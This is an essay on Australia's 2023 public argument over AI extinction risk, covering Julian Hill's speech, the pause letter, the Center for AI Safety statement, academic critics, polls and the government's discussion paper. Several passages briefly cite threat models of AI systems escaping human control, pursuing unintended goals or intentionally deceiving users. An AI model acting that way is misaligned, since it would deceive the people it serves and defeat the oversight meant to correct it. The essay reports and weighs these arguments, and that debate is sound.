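# Australia's public debate on AI extinction risk in 2023

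## Australia and the call for a pause, February to May 2023

In 2023 Australians began to argue in public about whether artificial intelligence could end humanity. Two statements from American non-profits prompted most of the argument. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers, academics, members of parliament and eventually the federal government responded, though they often addressed issues other than extinction.

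People at the time mixed up three terms. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow. Catastrophic risk covers harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity survives it, so a cyberattack that starved a country for a winter would be catastrophic but not existential. Most arguments for extinction risk concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

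The Labor Party had governed federally since May 2022 under Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, with the Coalition of the Liberal and National parties in opposition. AI policy fell mainly to Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, who had no AI law to administer. According to Information Age's *Govt prepared to step in with AI regulation*, Labor had inherited self-regulation under voluntary AI Ethics Principles. The Australian Human Rights Commission had complained in 2021 that such frameworks did little to protect rights, and the industry department's own Strategic Policy Division had warned in 2019 that existing law would be inadequate. In April 2023, The Conversation's *Calls to regulate AI are growing louder* described the national approach as "light touch".

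ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that brought the subject into ordinary conversation, had been public only since November 2022. Over the summer, Australian coverage of it focused on cheating in schools, and the first parliamentary warning about AGI began with that issue.

### Hill's speech of 6 February

Julian Hill, a Labor backbencher from Victoria, spoke in the House of Representatives on 6 February 2023, beginning with about a minute on students using AI to pass exams. According to the text on his website, Hill (2023), he then admitted that ChatGPT had written those words the night before. He went on to discuss the benefits and risks of AGI for Australia, and said the chatbot had written that part too. The risks it listed were job losses, bias in hiring and lending, uncertainty about who is responsible for a machine's mistakes, cyberattacks and disinformation. Hill added the risk of extinction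 himself, after a summer of talking with researchers.

He sorted the plausible risks into the disruptive, the catastrophic and the existential. He thought the first two were easy to imagine. He granted that the term existential "sounds and is inherently alarmist", and defined existential risks as those from events that would annihilate the potential of intelligent life on earth, or permanently and drastically curtail it. He said people who study asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics professionally were increasingly putting AGI at the top of their list. He saw two routes to disaster: humans might fail to control an AGI whose goals differed from theirs, or a malevolent actor might harness one for mass destruction.

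Hill told the House that he was drawing on an article by Wim Naudé and Otto Barten, *Artificial General Intelligence*, which the OECD had hosted on its AI policy site. His definition, list of hazards, two routes and call to start now all came from it. Naudé and Barten also cited the philosopher Toby Ord for a one-in-ten chance that AI causes human extinction in the next hundred years (Ord's figure was for existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction). They favoured a form of the precautionary principle, under which nobody would develop AGI until someone had shown it to be safe, and they suspected that controls on computer hardware might be the only workable way to enforce this. Hill gave no probability and proposed no limits on research.

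Hill conceded that nobody could say when, or whether, AGI would arrive, but he argued that preparing for it would take a long time. Nuclear non-proliferation and climate agreements had each taken decades of collective effort, and the world had only "finally and belatedly" begun to act together on climate. If controlling AGI needs a similar agreement, a government that waits for certainty will start too late. This argument is sound as far as it goes, because it requires only that AGI be a real possibility and that preparation be slow. The climate comparison is weaker than Hill suggested. Governments that delayed action on climate had decades of measurements, whereas his appeal to "listen to the science" was about risks that, by his own account, many doubted would materialise.

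In much of the rest, Hill went through government portfolios and gave a benefit and a danger for each. An AGI in the health system might find cures, or might eliminate the sick and the old as the best way to meet its goals. A system coordinating road traffic could save lives, but somebody could hack it and take over the vehicles. Hill, who chaired a defence committee, also warned that an adversary with AGI could conquer Australia. Most of these examples belong to his disruptive and catastrophic tiers.

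Hill listed several ways to work out what to do: a white paper, an expert inquiry, a parliamentary inquiry, a standing commission like the one on climate change, an international collaboration led by Australia, or some combination of these. He wanted the work to begin within that term of parliament, preferably that year. In the part of the speech he wrote himself, he mentioned legislation, regulation and public investment only as tools for such an inquiry to consider. The passage from ChatGPT more directly suggested that a responsible approach might include regulation, oversight and training for workers.

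The Guardian's report, which the Taipei Times reprinted the next day, led with the novelty of a speech partly written by ChatGPT and with the words "mass destruction". Hill had used those words about the malevolent actor. His other worry, that nobody would be in control, came at the end of the report.

Hill's warning came up again six weeks later, when Husic took questions at the National Press Club in Canberra. The Guardian's Paul Karp reminded him that Hill had warned of mass destruction from the military applications of AGI, and asked what the government was doing and whether he supported an inquiry or an international convention. In *Q&A at the Science Meets Parliament National Press Club address, ABC News*, Husic answered that he had been urging governments to think about AI ethics for more than five years, and joked about AI doing the work of journalists. He also said that about a month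 earlier he had "quietly" asked the National Science and Technology Council, the government's panel of senior scientists, how generative AI would develop and how governments should respond. He said inquiries were for parliament to decide, though the government was thinking about it. He did not address the idea of a convention or the warning of mass destruction.

The next question was whether AI would need its own laws, and Husic cited Robodebt, the previous government's unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. He added that if businesses failed to get their own frameworks right, the community would expect governments to step in, as they had after the data breaches at the telecommunications company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. All three were domestic failures that his audience remembered well, and none involved AGI.

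### The pause letter and its Australian readers

Husic gave his address on 22 March, according to the National Press Club of Australia's notice, *Believing in science and acting on science* (2023). The pause letter has the same date, but it became news on 29 March, when Perrigo (2023) reported it for TIME in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. Hill had spoken seven weeks before the TIME report.

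*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI development could continue. The letter's proposals for governments included dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic material, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

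The stated reason for the pause was that labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. Four questions in the letter set out the stakes: whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The last two describe existential risks, but the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and someone worried only about propaganda could sign it in good conscience.

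National coverage relied on news agencies. The public broadcaster SBS ran an agency story, *'Profound risks'*, in which every academic quoted worked at an American university. Business News Australia's *Musk, Wozniak, tech leaders sign open letter calling for pause* mentioned numerous Australian signatories without naming any, and explained the paperclip thought experiment, in which a machine told to maximise paperclips pursues that goal even if it kills people. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, used the strongest language. Its report *Experts demand time out in AI race* presented the pause as a way to stave off "AI-driven annihilation".

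Only the trade press reported which Australians had signed. InnovationAus' *Aussie academics join push to pause AI training beyond GPT-4* listed sixteen people at universities and government agencies. Going by their listed posts, perhaps six of them worked on computing or on the law and ethics of AI. They included the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney, Seth Lazar of the Australian National University, who leads a laboratory on machine intelligence and normative theory, and the computing professors Peter Vamplew and Richard Dazeley. Others on the list specialised in molecular evolution, mathematics and materials science. Few Australian signatories published their reasons, so for most of them it is unclear which of the four worries led them to sign.

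Rodolfo Ocampo, a doctoral student at the University of New South Wales who had left Google in 2020, explained why he signed the call for a pause in The Conversation's *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher*. He borrowed the writer Stewart Brand's picture of society as layers that change at different rates. Technology is near the top, where fast change brings innovation, and law, infrastructure and culture are further down, where slower change provides stability. Ocampo argued that AI was now moving faster than people could understand or regulate it, and might forcethe lower layers to change too fast for safety. To the objection that China would catch up, he replied that talent and computing power were concentrated in a handful of leading labs, which were well ahead. He also said that slowing down was wise whether or not AI ever reached general superintelligence, so his case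 did not depend on the risk of extinction.

Bill Simpson-Young and Tiberio Caetano, who run the Gradient Institute, an independent AI research body, signed too. Caetano and Ocampo both appeared in *Open Letter Calls for Pause on AI Development*, an item Lu (2023) produced for the community radio programme The Wire. Later in the year, in a podcast that the Gradient Institute publicised, Caetano said the point of the letter had been "sounding the alarm" at a time when few people recognised the problems of large language models. Simpson-Young thought the letter had succeeded in getting attention, "whether or not it was ever pragmatic" to pause. Both men made these comments after it was clear that no pause had happened.

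Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute and the best-known Australian in the field, refused to sign the letter. "It won't work. It is the wrong action," he told Plunkett, in *The pause AI movement is remarkable, but won't work*. He wanted AI deployed carefully but did not want research to stop, and he asked what six months was supposed to achieve. He thought the signatories had the danger backwards, because the trouble with AI was that it was too stupid, not too smart. On the AI Australia Podcast (2023) of 19 April, the presenters complained that the proposed moratorium lacked boundaries and guardrails, and they treated the Future of Life Institute's involvement as a warning sign. They pointed listeners to the American linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote a paper cited in the letter's first reference and was telling policymakers not to be distracted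 by AI hype.

Walsh's objection is a good one against a pause justified by present harms. If the damage comes from careless use of unreliable systems, halting the training of larger ones does not reduce it. The objection has less force against the fear of losing control of systems that nobody had trained yet, because it then depends on whether "too stupid" would stay true. Simpson-Young answered that current harms should not stop anyone from working on future ones. Little of this exchange reached the general press.

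### Ministers and the opposition

No federal minister, including Husic, seems to have replied publicly to the pause letter. In Britain, a member of parliament asked about the letter on 30 March and a minister answered on 17 April. Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said little more than that industry voices mattered and that there were doubts about whether some of the signatures were genuine.

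The National Science and Technology Council happened to meet in Canberra on 29 March, the day the letter made news, and it discussed AI. Albanese opened the meeting and Husic attended. Professor Genevieve Bell presented the rapid report on generative AI that Husic had commissioned. According to the published summary, *National Science and Technology Council* (Australia's Chief Scientist, 2023), members talked about productivity, future jobs, misinformation and regulation. These topics are close to the list ChatGPT had written for Hill. The summary does not mention AGI or the letter.

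By mid-May the political argument centred on truth and bias. In *Control AI or risk '1984' future*, published in The Australian on 15 May, Varga and Yim (2023) reported that the Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, feared an Orwellian future. She wrote that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard would have suited the Ministry of Truth because they could present fiction as fact and give misinformation "a veneer of objective truth". Whoever controlled the technology, she warned, might end up controlling the past, the present and the future. James Paterson, the opposition's home affairs spokesman, warned that special interests, or ideologies at odds with liberal democratic values, could capture AI. He wanted companies to explain how they trained and moderated their models, and the government to help ensure that AI was deployed ethically and transparently.

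The Coalition had a new reason to care about AI because The Australian had just revealed that Bard produced answers supporting the proposed Indigenous Voice to parliament, the subject of a referendum due later that year. Bard's answers also praised Albanese but called the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, and his predecessor, Scott Morrison, "controversial". The opposition could complain about this bias immediately. Misinformation, job losses and faulty automation were also easy to take up, since they had known victims and agencies already responsible for dealing with them, whereas AGI had only been the subject of a backbencher's speech.

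A newspaper story built around an essay on disinformation will naturally quote people on disinformation, so it would be weak evidence alone. But Husic's answers in March, the council's agenda and the story's choice of experts support the same conclusion. Walsh, who had rejected the pause, told the paper that people would "drown in a sea of fake information". Caetano, who had signed the letter, spoke about AI manipulating people, and neither the pause nor extinction came up.

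By then Husic had flagged legislation on the use of AI. His spokesman said the council's advice had arrived in late March and was still under consideration. He said it dealt with the "near term implications" of generative AI.

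## How the press, academics and the public took the extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Its appeal centred on extinction, a word the pause letter had not used. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with the signatures of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The heads of three leading laboratories also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft signed too, but leaders of Meta did not.

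The Center for AI Safety kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short on purpose. In the preamble, it explained that people found the most severe risks difficult to raise, and that a succinct statement might help them do so and show how many experts shared the concern. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the Washington Post that useful policy discussion had to wait for "widespread acknowledgment of the stakes" (Sirignani 2023, *Alarm Over AI And The Risk Of Human Extinction*). But the one-sentence statement gives no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would happen, so journalists and critics had to supply their own, and these differed.

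### What Australian outlets reported

In the ABC News article *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Vincent wrote that the biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison". Hendrycks told him by email that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Most of the other quotations came from Connor Leahy, who ran the London company Conjecture and supported the statement. Leahy said that nobody in the field understood how the new models worked, and compared this to doing biology before anyone knew what a cell was. That is a good reason for unease, but it does not explain how a poorly understood system would kill everyone. Vincent quoted no sceptics or Australians.

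The New Daily's *Artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction* included no sceptic or Australian either, but it did reproduce six risks from the centre's website. Malicious people could turn AI into a weapon. Misinformation could leave society less able to handle its problems. A system trained on a faulty objective could pursue it in ways that harm people. People could become enfeebled by handing over too many important tasks, and a small group could use AI to lock in an oppressive regime. AI systems could also suddenly develop new goals or abilities, causing people to lose control of them. The centre described these as ways AI might contribute to "large-scale risks", a wider category than extinction. The New Daily also quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who said, "Our letter mainstreamed pausing, this mainstreams extinction."

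Cyber Daily's *AI devs warn AI could lead to human extinction* (2023) drew on the same list but presented everything on it, including misinformation, as a way AI could wipe out the human race. This made the centre's case look weaker than it was, because it is hard to see how misinformation alone could kill everyone. Unlike the ABC and The New Daily, Cyber Daily included critics' views. It repeated Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's comment to the BBC that current AI was "nowhere near capable enough" for these risks to materialise. It also quoted Geoff Webb of Monash University, who saw good reasons for concern but called predictions of the end of humanity "overblown". In the longer version of his comment that Sirignani published, Webb advised Australians to "be alert, not alarmed" and to invest in training and research.

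SBS News' *Leading AI experts warn the technology could lead to the extinction* (2023), a video item from 31 May, named an Australian signatory, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University. The summary of Kwon's *Tech experts fear AI could end humanity without proper controls*, also for SBS, moved directly from the extinction of humanity to the federal government's 1 June discussion paper on AI misinformation, as if the paper were a response to that threat. Neither SBS summary mentions a critic or how AI could cause extinction. In the Guardian, Abdul's *Hundreds of tech leaders call for world to treat AI as danger* (2023) reported the one-sentence statement and its signatories on 30 May.

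The ABC's current affairs programme 7.30 explored the reasoning further in an interview with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and had signed the statement. McAuley, in *Artificial intelligence and public policy*, thought the warning sounded like a slogan from an Extinction Rebellion protester but found Russell's explanation "logical and credible". McAuley thought the danger came from what people leave out when they delegate a task. In a TED talk that McAuley also recommended, Russell used the example of fetching a cup of coffee. A person makes reasonable assumptions without noticing, but an AI system must be given each one as an explicit constraint. With a bigger task and a more capable system, an omission could be fatal. McAuley mentions no opposing guest in the eight-minute interview.

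In early August The Minefield, a discussion programme on ABC Radio National, invited the Monash philosopher Robert Sparrow to discuss the threat from AI. ABC's *Does AI pose a threat to human life* (2023), the programme note, quoted the extinction statement but gave more space to the worry that doomsday scenarios were distracting people from the way everyday use of AI was already corrupting language and the transmission of knowledge. It did not explain how AI might cause extinction.

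These items are too few to characterise the Australian press. Among them, the fullest argument between a signatory and a critic appeared in Information Age, which interviewed Goldstein and Tim Miller, a professor who co-directed an AI ethics centre at the University of Melbourne. The magazine leaned towards Miller. It opened with researchers who thought the statement was "all hype", and it cited the American critics Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender in support of his view.

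### The word-predictor argument

Miller had objected on Twitter on 30 May. "The most powerful AI we know how to build predicts word sequences," he wrote, whereas the world had just had a pandemic and many countries had nuclear weapons ready to use. He told Information Age that it was "ridiculous" to put AI on the same level as these threats. The idea that a superintelligent agent would develop its own goals, take control of physical resources and decide to destroy humanity was "speculative", he said, because it relied on intelligence emerging from an advanced form of predictive text. Pursuit's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?*, an article from Miller's university, described a less dramatic fear, in which the machine need not decide to destroy anyone: however carefully people program AI, they might inadvertently build an algorithm that relentlessly pursues goals contrary to human interests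 and might become smart enough to threaten humanity.

Matt Duckham, a professor of geospatial sciences at RMIT University in Melbourne, put the objection more strongly. In an RMIT media release with comments from four academics, *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, he called the statement "an astonishing overreaction" that its signatories would come to feel sheepish about. He described the technology as "just statistical models of word frequencies". He expected it to disrupt many industries, often for the worse, but said none of this would be apocalyptic. Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University made a related point in The Conversation, which McAuley quoted. Bennett wrote that the models learned slowly and needed immense volumes of data to form concepts that people pick up from a few examples.

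Much of this criticism was a fair description of the AI systems of 2023, although "word frequencies" understated what language models do. They base each prediction on the whole preceding passage and do not simply count how often words occur. The signatories could accept the description because Hendrycks's warning in the press release was about "future AI systems". Narayanan's criticism left open what those systems might do, but Duckham forecast what AI would never do and based his forecast on what AI was like at the time.

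Later developments have badly weakened this argument. By late 2026 the leading models still learned in large part by predicting text, but they also worked for long periods as agents, often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Training a system to predict words evidently limits it far less than Duckham supposed. This removes one reason for dismissing extinction risk, but it does not establish that the risk is high. That depends on whether people can control such systems and on what the systems would do if people could not.

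Some Australian academics kept using the argument after 2023. The Conversation later asked five academics whether AI posed an existential risk. Three said no, including Aaron Snoswell of the Queensland University of Technology, and two said yes, including Shafiabady. Snoswell still described the models as "stochastic parrots", though he granted that a future technology could change his assessment. Simon Coghlan, deputy director of the Melbourne centre, took a more careful position than Duckham's, and one that is harder to refute. He accepted that a breakthrough was possible but said nobody could assume it would happen.

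### Precedent, regulation and motive

Miller's comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons rests on their track record, which AI extinction lacks, and not on how clever AI is. Lisa Given, an information scientist at RMIT, similarly contrasted "real and immediate" threats with technologies that "may never materialise". The record of pandemics and nuclear weapons justifies more confidence that they can kill millions. It is less helpful on extinction, because no pandemic or war has come near to killing everyone, and the claim that one could is also speculative. Requiring a precedent before taking extinction seriously would therefore rule out acting on any extinction risk.

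Part of the dispute was over what the statement meant. Information Age reported that, according to the signatories, AI carried "the same risks to human life" as nuclear weapons or pandemics. The signatories had called for the risk of extinction from AI to be given priority alongside those dangers, but had not claimed that the probabilities were equal. Someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at one per cent could consistently sign the statement. But the centre had chosen the comparison for its force, so it was partly responsible when people took it literally.

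Goldstein told Information Age that the biggest difference between AI and the other threats was that AI was "completely unregulated", and asked whether anyone would let private companies develop nuclear weapons or super viruses for profit without oversight. He did not try to show that the threats were similarly probable. "Completely" was an exaggeration, since privacy, consumer and discrimination law already applied to many uses of AI in Australia. His analogy also depends on AI belonging in the same class as a super virus, which Miller denied. Goldstein based this on Hinton's view that technologists were creating "a new form of life" that might replace humans as the dominant one, but Information Age printed no argument for this claim about the future.

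His practical proposal, that regulators monitor AI for "dangerous capabilities", was better. He named four: hacking computers, intentionally deceiving users, changing their beliefs and making complex plans. Researchers can test for each without first agreeing whether superintelligence is possible. In The Conversation's later feature, Niusha Shafiabady, who also works at the Australian Catholic University, noted that AI laboratories now track hazards such as large-scale biological and cyber attacks.

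Miller also suspected the signatories' motives. He said AI companies had a "commercial motivation to overhype this technology", because people who believe it will outsmart everyone will also believe it is worth buying. That is a sound reason to discount Altman's signature as evidence, though it doesn't show that the statement is false. It applies less well to Hinton, who had left Google so that he could voice his concerns, or to a philosopher at a Catholic university.

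### Whether one risk crowds out another

Nearly all the critics said the statement drew attention away from something more pressing, but they disagreed about what that was. For Miller it was harm to poor people and people of colour, while Given listed chatbots that present false information convincingly, hiring tools built on biased data, the use of copyrighted work without consent, and image-based abuse. Matthew Warren, who directed RMIT's cyber security centre, thought the hype took attention from global warming, pollution and famine. Although he urged people not to dwell on "speculative doomsday scenarios", he said the biggest AI risk was how authoritarian countries such as China and Russia would develop the technology, possibly including autonomous weapons. Fan Yang, a media researcher at RMIT, did not reject the extinction risk outright, but said it depended on how people designed, supervised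 and used AI, and that already disadvantaged groups would probably bear most of the harm.

A risk can distract from other problems and still be real, so this objection has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. The critics were making a claim about how attention works, and they offered no measurements to support it. The claim has some merit where resources are fixed, since a minister's office has only so many staff and a bill on one subject can delay a bill on another. Public debate is less limited. Four RMIT academics used the extinction statement as an occasion to tell newsrooms about discrimination and job losses, and Miller used it to bring up harms to disadvantaged people. Some remedies, such as independent testing before a model's release, also address both extinction risk and present harms. Hendrycks had asked in the press release for action on misinformation and malicious use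 as well as extinction, and Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued in August that people could talk about both.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales had refused to sign the pause letter, saying that AI was too stupid, not too smart. His later book *God AI*, which Bill Browne reviewed for The Point in September 2026, explains how superintelligent AI could end life on earth. According to Browne, Walsh gives several reasons why such AI might prove out of reach, but expects it to arrive, probably within this lifetime, and thinks people are right to worry about extinction. Walsh writes that the lessons of past extinctions and other existential threats "are, I fear, disappointingly modest".

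Walsh still does not side with the signatories. He accuses AI's boosters of overrating intelligence and neglecting power, and points out that corporations are already more capable than any individual. He also links the fear of extinction to ideologies including effective altruism and longtermism, though Browne was unsure why their believers' fears should be wrong if Walsh's were credible. Walsh's emphasis has changed considerably, but his two positions are consistent, because in 2023 he was describing the systems people were using and the book is largely about systems that nobody has built.

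### What the public thought

The polling company Ipsos happened to be surveying people about AI when the statement came out. Between 26 May and 9 June 2023 it questioned 22,816 adults in 31 countries, including about 1,000 online in Australia. Ipsos' *Australians most nervous globally about AI* reported that 69% of Australians were nervous, the highest share of any country surveyed, against an average of 52%. Only 40% were excited, against an average of 54%.

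According to *AI is making the world more nervous*, Ipsos asked people whether products and services that use AI made them nervous. The question did not mention extinction, so people worried about their jobs would give the same answer as people worried about human extinction. David Elliott, who directed Ipsos in Australia, attributed the nervousness to concerns about jobs, the economy and the safety of personal data. The figure also cannot show whether the extinction statement frightened anyone, because interviewing began four days before the statement appeared and Ipsos published one result for the whole period.

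Roy Morgan, an Australian pollster, surveyed 1,481 people aged 16 and over by text message from 9 to 11 August 2023, with an advocacy group called the Campaign for AI Safety. *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023) reports that 20% answered yes and 80% no when asked whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". The question is ambiguous, because a person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could reasonably give either answer.

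In *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) reported the results of a University of Queensland survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,141 adults, conducted online in January and February 2024. Eight in ten agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, a question that closely followed the wording of the extinction statement. In their article, the researchers described this as support for preventing "catastrophic risks", which is a broader category. They also found that 86% wanted a new government body to regulate AI and that two-thirds would support a six-month pause in its development.

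The two 80% results do not conflict. People can want governments to prevent something they think unlikely, just as they insure houses they do not expect to burn down. When the Queensland researchers asked about likelihood, about one in three respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. That is more than Roy Morgan's one in five, but the period was longer and respondents had a scale to choose from. Depending on the question, about a fifth to a third of Australians therefore believed in extinction risk in 2023 and early 2024. The Campaign for AI Safety had a reason to want a high number, and so perhaps did the Queensland survey's funder, which was part of the effective altruism movement.

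Such questions may also create some of the belief they measure. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that a survey asking AI researchers for the probability of extinction promoted the idea by its framing. This is a greater concern in polls of the public, because many respondents may never have considered the matter before being asked.

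Australians raised other concerns when asked open questions. Noetel and colleagues argued that government and the media were focusing on different risks from those that mattered most to Australians, because their respondents ranked "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" first among the things government should prevent. But those respondents were choosing from a list, and few people would give a catastrophe a low priority. When Roy Morgan asked people to explain in their own words why they thought AI created more problems than it solved, they most often mentioned job losses, followed by the need for regulation and the potential for misuse. Roy Morgan repeated the exercise two years later for *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). The share who saw a risk of extinction had risen to 25%, in a sample that now began at age 18, but the most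 common complaint was that AI weakened people's ability to think for themselves.

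## The minister's discussion paper and the debate in parliament, June to September 2023

On 1 June 2023, two days after the extinction statement, Husic opened a public consultation on how to regulate AI. He released his department's 42-page discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, and the rapid report on generative AI that Genevieve Bell had presented to the National Science and Technology Council in March. Startup Daily's *The Australian government wants feedback on regulating artificial intelligence and its risks* placed the release amid growing fears of an "existential threat to humanity". Information Age mentioned the warnings of extinction and then wrote that the government wanted safeguards "to prevent these potential harms".

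The papers were probably not a reply to the extinction statement. The scientists had delivered their report two months before the statement appeared, and the department can hardly have written its 42-page paper in the two days after it. But Husic had to promote the papers in a week when interviewers wanted to talk about extinction.

### What the papers covered

The rapid report covered the opportunities and risks of generative AI over the coming years. According to Information Age, the scientists found risks in the technical systems, in the settings where people used them, and in society and the economy as a whole. How far these risks materialised would depend on what governments, industries, developers and consumers did. The scientists also warned that a few large, mostly American companies held the resources for generative AI, and that this posed potential risks to Australia.

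The discussion paper had a more administrative purpose and was concerned with adoption as much as safety. The Australian Government described it as a search for gaps in existing governance and for further mechanisms "to support the development and adoption of AI". According to Cyber Daily's *Australian government releases discussion paper on the responsible use of AI* (2023), the department noted that Australians generally distrusted AI and hoped that appropriate safeguards would build trust. The department also cited estimates that AI and automation could add between $1.1 trillion and $4 trillion to the economy by the early 2030s.

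Gizmodo Australia's *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)* (2023) listed the harms the department had in mind. People could use AI to encourage self-harm, spread misinformation or make deepfakes that influence elections. Models could discriminate, invent answers or expose private data. The department also listed many laws that already applied, including consumer and privacy law and the Online Safety Act, under which a commissioner could order the removal of abusive images even if AI had made them.

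Extinction is not among the harms in Gizmodo Australia's summary of the discussion paper, nor does it appear in four law firms' summaries for their clients. If the department discussed it, these readers did not think it worth reporting. Some respondents to the consultation noticed the same thing. *Submission to government* (2023), which one person prepared with AI Safety Melbourne, complained that the paper "overlooks the catastrophic risks of highly capable AI systems".

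The department had also excluded several subjects from the paper's scope, including national security, the labour market, intellectual property and AI built specifically for military use. AI with both military and civilian uses remained in scope. In February, Hill had said AGI could lead to disaster if a malevolent actor used it for mass destruction or if people lost control of it. The first danger was largely a matter of national security, so most of it was out of scope. The second was not excluded, but the paper had no obvious place for it.

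Respondents who wanted to raise extinction risk had to fit it under one of the paper's 20 questions, which Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* reproduced in full. Question 2, the most open, asked which potential risks Australia's existing regulation did not cover. Question 10 asked whether the government should ban any high-risk applications or technologies completely, and question 12 gave social scoring and some uses of facial recognition as examples of possible bans. Seven questions concerned a risk-based approach, which places heavier duties on uses of AI judged more dangerous and few or none on the rest. The consultation was to last eight weeks, until 26 July, though the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* later gave its closing date as 4 August.

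The department listed moratoriums among the tools a government might use, but this did not amount to considering the pause letter's request that companies stop training new systems. In *An AI balancing act*, Mellis and Thomas (2023) gave as examples of moratoriums the bans on ChatGPT in schools and the European Union's proposed ban on social scoring, which restrict how people use finished systems.

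### Where a general-purpose model would fall

The department attached a possible risk-based framework with three tiers. Low-risk applications, such as spam filters and shopping recommendations, had limited, reversible or brief impacts. Medium-risk applications, such as software that assesses creditworthiness or helps employers choose staff, had high impacts that were ongoing and hard to undo. High-risk applications, such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, had very high impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual". According to Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023), an organisation could assess a low-risk application itself with little formality, while a high-risk one would need external audits. The framework also covered notices to users, explanations of decisions, staff training and human sign-off for some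 decisions.

Under the draft, as Mellis and Thomas explained it, each organisation would work out the risk level of the application it proposed. A general-purpose model like GPT-4 could be used in applications at different risk levels. A shop's chatbot that directed customers to the right service would be low risk, an employer's use of the model to assess job applicants would be medium risk, and a surgical robot with the model built in would be high risk. The company that trained the model could not work out a risk level in this way, because nobody had yet chosen a use when it finished training.

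Classifying the model directly gives different answers depending on whether one uses the examples or the definitions. Mellis and Thomas included general chatbots among the low-risk examples, which would put ChatGPT in the bottom tier. But human extinction would be systemic, irreversible and perpetual, so anyone who thought a model might contribute to it would have to put that model in the top tier. The tiers described in the law firms' summaries depend on how bad the impact would be, not on how likely it is. A regulator would put a great many models in the top tier if it classified them by their worst conceivable outcome, but in the bottom tier if it went by their most common use.

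The top tier was also very broad. A surgical robot that could kill one patient would share it with a system that could kill everyone, because both harms are irreversible. The duties suited the robot, because an auditor can check a machine that has a known job in an operating theatre, and a surgeon can supervise it. But if the fear is that developers will lose control of a model during training or soon after its release, duties that begin when a hospital buys it come too late.

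The department had seen part of the difficulty. In question 19 it asked how a risk-based approach might apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models, and in question 20 whether the duties should fall on developers, deployers or both. North (2023), in *Calculated risk*, considered this important for business, because many products run on the same underlying model and lawmakers might regulate it twice, inconsistently. He also pointed out that the draft, although modelled on the European Union's, lacked its category of unacceptable risk, for uses the law would ban.

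Goldstein's proposal that regulators monitor AI for dangerous capabilities would have filled much of this gap, since testing for those capabilities does not depend on how a model is used. The Gradient Institute's *Submission response to AI regulation discussion paper* (2023) said the department's approach neither acknowledged nor addressed the new risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

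### Husic's answers

On the morning of the release, David Koch, the host of Channel Seven's breakfast programme Sunrise, read the extinction statement aloud, repeated the word "extinction" for emphasis and asked what regulation Australia needed. Husic replied that the government was opening a discussion and that the community was concerned about the technology "getting ahead of itself" (*Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*). Koch then asked him to explain the risk and what AI could do. Husic said that recent versions of ChatGPT had surprised people, then turned to automated decision-making and gave Robodebt as his example.

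Robodebt, the unlawful welfare-debt scheme that Husic had also cited in March, ran from 2015 to 2019 and affected hundreds of thousands of people. It averaged people's annual income from tax records over the fortnights of the year and demanded money back where the average did not match what they had reported. Many of them had earned unevenly and owed nothing. A royal commission was still investigating the scheme when Husic spoke. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, but it fell within the consultation's scope because, as Cornwalls noted, the department had included automated decisions that involve no AI. It has very little to do with how a future AI system might escape human control.

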